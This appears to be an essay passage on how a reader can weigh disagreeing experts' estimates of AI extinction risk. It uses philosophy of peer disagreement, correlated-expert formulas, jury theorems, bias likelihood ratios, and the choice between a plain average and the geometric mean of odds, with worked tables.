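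The view requires a person's reasons for discounting a peer's opinion to be independent of the reasoning the two disagree about. The friend who got $43 can point out that the other has had too much wine, but cannot argue that the other must be wrong because the answer is $43.

Some philosophers think people may stick to their own opinions. They argue that everyone has evidence they cannot fully share, such as intuitions, or that people have no choice but to trust their own minds. Others take a position in between. Jennifer Lackey points out that if a colleague denied that 2 + 2 = 4, one should doubt the colleague, not the arithmetic. Thomas Kelly imagines two people whose evidence supports a probability of 30%, but who misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Compromising on 80% would not make their estimate reasonable.

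Philosophers have not settled this dispute. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends moving one's view towards that of a peer who disagrees, against critics who had said the idea could no longer be defended. Justin reads the independence rule more narrowly than usual, so that people have to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Someone whose normally sensible colleague denies that the Black Death happened need not then doubt that it did. But Justin accepts that the wider question is still open, namely whether evidence about one's own reliability should change one's beliefs about the subject itself. If it should, he thinks moving towards peers probably follows.

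Hinton apparently adjusts his estimate for other people's views, since he puts the risk at 10 to 20% when his own judgement would be above 50%. If he is taking a plain average, he must give other people more weight in total than himself, because an equal split between 50% and 0% would come to 25%. That is sensible, because there are many of them.

A reader has an easier task than Hinton or LeCun. The main arguments for sticking to one's own opinion rest on a person's own intuitions and trust in their own mind, and a reader has neither man's intuitions. To a reader, they are two people with similar careers and opposite conclusions. They are probably not exactly equal as judges of AI risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of case to judging weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but someone who cannot tell which is heavier has to decide as if they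 did.

The independence rule applies to readers too. It is circular to argue that LeCun cannot be a serious judge of AI risk because he denies the risk, or that Hinton must have lost his judgement because he is frightened. It is fair to point out LeCun's mistake about the table, because anyone can check it without taking a side on extinction.

Kelly's example suggests a limit to this approach. Readers who have followed some of the arguments have evidence besides the experts' opinions, and they should use it. If a reader finds that LeCun's guardrails depend on solving a problem nobody has solved yet, the reader has good reason to give LeCun's confidence less than equal weight.

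### What are ten experts worth?

So far this has been about one expert against another, but people usually cite several at once. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts whose errors are correlated is only as informative as some smaller number of independent experts. In the simplest case, *n* experts are equally accurate, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The effective number of experts is then:

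*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from how errors cancel in an average. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent experts' estimates has error variance *v* ÷ *n*. Errors with correlation *r* cancel less well, and the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate.

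| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | None | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent experts, and adding more of them never raises that number above 2. Clemen and Winkler call upper limits like this "remarkably low".

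High correlations between experts are quite normal. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Experts in the same field usually have similar training and look at the same data. (Correlated answers are not quite the same as correlated errors, though, because two experts who were always right would also agree perfectly.)

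Nobody knows the correlation for estimates of AI risk, because measuring it would require knowing the right answer. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the formula still shows how little evidence a long list of names might provide. This applies to the signatories of the extinction statement and to any list of skeptics, since people on each side share theories.

A reader who has already heard from several deep-learning pioneers would probably learn more from a biologist or a computer security specialist than from another pioneer. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent experts. A sixth from the same school of thought raises this to only 1.71, while an equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67, if the reader gives that person's opinion enough weight. Broomell and Budescu cite a related result by Robin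 Hogarth, that adding someone who thinks differently can help a group more than adding the most accurate person available.

### Evidence that misleads everyone

The formula treats experts' opinions as numbers with errors, while an older approach treats them as votes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet argued that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

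Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that votes in real groups are almost never independent, because any common cause can make them dependent, even one unrelated to the question. For instance, jurors in a sweltering courtroom may all think less clearly, so their mistakes will tend to occur together even if they never speak to one another.

Shared evidence can also mislead many people in the same way. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage, most jurors will get the verdict wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

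Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each expert gets those questions right 75% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right only 25% of the time. A single expert will then be right on 65% of all questions, and a majority of three on about 71%. The majority of a very large group will be right on close to 80% but never more, because it gets almost every misleading question wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize their version of the theorem as saying that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

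AI experts also share most of their evidence. Many skeptics rely on the fact that people have always been able to switch off the machines they built. If this record is a poor guide to superintelligence, it will mislead nearly all of them together. Some concerned experts rely instead on the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, which could be just as misleading about machines that evolution did not produce. Asking more experts who rely on the same evidence will not show whether that evidence is a good guide.

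Talking makes experts less independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann don't see this as a reason for them to avoid one another. When people exchange information, each ideally becomes more likely to be right, and the group benefits. Ng and Hinton were therefore right to seek a consensus through discussion, but if researchers reach one, it should not count as thousands of separate opinions.

### How much is a biased expert's opinion worth?

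Some people think readers should ignore an expert with a financial interest in AI, or even treat his reassurance as a reason to worry. Ignoring his reassurance is right only if he would be equally likely to offer it whether or not AI were dangerous, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. His reassurance is a reason to worry only if he would be more likely to offer it if AI were dangerous.

Suppose the risk from AI is either low or high, and an unbiased expert has a two-thirds chance of judging it correctly. The expert will then be skeptical with probability 2/3 if the risk is low and 1/3 if it is high, so the expert's skepticism has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of low risk. For two such skeptics who judge independently, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 = 4.

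Now suppose an expert has an interest that would make him skeptical anyway with probability 0.6, whatever the truth is. With the remaining probability of 0.4, he judges the matter as an unbiased expert would. His chance of being skeptical is then:

- 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.867 if the risk is low
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.733 if the risk is high

The ratio is 0.867 ÷ 0.733, or about 1.18. His skepticism is still evidence of low risk, but not much.

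If two skeptics have separate interests, each of which may or may not affect its owner, the ratios multiply to about 1.40. If they share one interest, such as the same employer's, it either affects both of them or neither. The chance that both are skeptical is then:

- 0.6 + 0.4 × 4/9 = 0.778 if the risk is low
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/9 = 0.644 if the risk is high

This gives a ratio of about 1.21, so the second expert adds almost no evidence. The last column of the table shows the resulting belief of a reader who began by thinking low and high risk equally likely.

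| Who is skeptical | Likelihood ratio for low risk | Probability of low risk afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unbiased expert | 2 | 67% |
| Two unbiased experts | 4 | 80% |
| One expert with an interest | 1.18 | 54% |
| Two experts with separate interests | 1.40 | 58% |
| Two experts who share one interest | 1.21 | 55% |

Adding more skeptics with the same interest eventually weakens the evidence. If ten of them are all skeptical, the ratio falls to about 1.01. Even if the risk were low, ten experts judging freely would all be skeptical less than 2% of the time, so when all ten agree, the shared interest is by far the best explanation.

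A worried verdict from an expert with this interest, by contrast, is rarer than one from an unbiased expert but just as informative. He can be worried only if the interest did not affect him, so the chance of a worried verdict is 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267 if the risk is high and 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133 if it is low. The ratio is 2 in favour of high risk, the same as for an unbiased expert.

The same calculation applies to people with an interest in alarm. If someone's salary depends on AI being dangerous, his warning has a ratio of only 1.18 with these numbers, but a conclusion from him that the danger is small counts in full. It can be hard to tell which conclusion an interest favors. Readers should discount warnings from Anthropic's staff if Ng is right that AI companies profit from fear, but give them full weight if the company mainly wants to reassure investors.

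The figure of 0.6 is invented, but the main result does not depend on it. With a probability of 0.2 the ratio for one skeptic would be 1.57, and with 0.9 it would be 1.04. The ratio stays above 1 unless the interest always determines the expert's opinion, in which case it is exactly 1 and the opinion provides no evidence. Bias of this kind therefore weakens testimony but does not reverse it, so it would be a mistake to become more worried because LeCun, who has an AI company, is not worried.

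However, an expert's reassurance can be evidence of danger if the interest has more influence when the danger is real, as it might if a company hired reassuring experts only after its own research had found a problem. If the interest produces skepticism with probability 0.9 when the risk is high but only 0.3 when it is low, the ratio for low risk is about 0.82, so reassurance is weak evidence that the risk is high. But anyone who accuses AI companies of this needs evidence that they know of a danger they are hiding, not just that they sell AI.

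### How can anyone combine 10% with one in ten million?

Many experts put a number on the risk, and some of their estimates are far apart. If a concerned expert puts the risk at 10% and a reader wants to combine this with Ng's hypothetical figure of one in 10 million, the two most common methods give very different answers.

The plain average adds the two probabilities and divides by two, which gives 5%. The other method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. For a number as small as Ng's, the odds are practically the same as the probability. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives:

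√(0.11 × 0.0000001) ≈ 0.0001

That is a probability of about 0.01%, or one in 9,500. The plain average is more than 400 times as high.

The plain average makes sense if the reader thinks that one of the two experts is about right but has no idea which. The reader then sees a 50% chance that the risk is 10% and a 50% chance that it is practically zero, which comes to 5%. With a plain average, no single expert can cancel everyone else's concern by giving a tiny number. With the geometric mean of odds, if Ng had said one in 10 billion, the result would have fallen to about one in 300,000, and if one expert says exactly 0%, as Jensen Huang did, the result is zero whatever the others think.

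However, the plain average is very sensitive to high estimates. If a third expert gives 99%, the average jumps from 5% to 36%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 1%. Someone who distrusts alarming numbers more than reassuring ones will naturally prefer the geometric mean. The geometric mean also treats tenfold differences alike, so the gap between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 matters as much as the gap between one in a million and one in 10 million. This works well when everyone is estimating the same small quantity and their errors are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

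Another, more technical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too. The reader therefore gets the same answer whether they combine the estimates before or after the evidence arrives, while the plain average gives slightly different answers.

The plain average seems the better choice for this pair of estimates. The two numbers come from incompatible views of what advanced AI would be like, so they do not look like noisy measurements of the same thing. Ng himself called the assumptions behind his figure debatable. The geometric mean depends heavily on how tiny that figure is, even though much of the uncertainty is about whether his whole approach is right. But the average of 5% mostly reflects the choice of a concerned expert who said 10%. Choosing one who said 2% would have produced an average of 1%.

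Giving the experts unequal weights also changes the geometric mean of odds proportionally more than the plain average. If a reader gives Ng twice as much weight as the concerned expert, the plain average falls from 5% to 3.3%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%, a tenth of its value under equal weights.

Both methods are kinds of average, so neither can give an estimate outside the range of the experts' own. That limit is wrong when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors both start from a 50% chance that a patient is ill, run independent tests, and each arrive at 80%. Together the tests support a probability of 94%, but averaging gives 80%. Averaging suits AI risk better because the experts have mostly seen the same evidence and disagree about what it means.

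### Are the experts estimating the same thing?

Combining estimates makes sense only if they cover the same event over the same period, and estimates of AI risk rarely do. Ng's figure covers one scenario, in which a rogue AI wipes out humanity within 100 years. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated the chance of extinction or an equally permanent loss of power, and the survey's basic question had no deadline. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within a decade.

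These differences can be larger than the disagreements. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to 65% over a century. A risk of 10% per century would be only about 1% per decade. (The true risk is unlikely to be constant, since it depends on when people build very capable systems.)

The event each estimate covers also matters. Suppose a concerned expert's 10% consists of a 3% chance of extinction and a 7% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Only the 3% is even roughly comparable with Ng's figure, and the simple average of those two numbers is 1.5%.

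Before combining experts' estimates, a reader should check which event and period each one covers, and convert them to a common event and period where possible. Where this is not possible, reporting the estimates separately is better than averaging them.

### From belief to precaution

The philosophical debate about disagreement concerns only what people should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does not address their moral and practical reasons. Someone can be very unsure whether a house will burn down and still easily decide to insure it.

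Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss and the cost of the precaution as well as the probability. Suppose some measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected number of lives it would save is:

| Estimate of the risk | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (the concerned expert) | 80 million |
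| 5% (plain average) | 40 million |
| 0.01% (geometric mean of odds) | 80,000 |
| One in 10 million (Ng's figure) | 80 |

The plain average also suits decisions like this because expected losses are proportional to probability. A reader who thinks two experts are equally likely to be right should expect a loss halfway between the losses their probabilities imply, which is what the plain average gives.

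A reader could support a measure that places little burden on anyone, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, even if the risk is 0.01%. A long pause in AI development would be much more drastic. If it led to a million deaths by delaying new medicines, it would clearly be worth it at a risk of 5% but clearly not at 0.01%, so the decision would depend on which of the two methods of averaging the reader used.

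Expected values have their own problems. A pause might not reduce the risk by a tenth, and might even increase it if the most careful companies stopped while others carried on. Many people also distrust any calculation in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. But if the drastic measure would work as intended, the calculation shows that it breaks even at a risk of about one in 800, so a reader only needs to decide whether the risk is above or below that.
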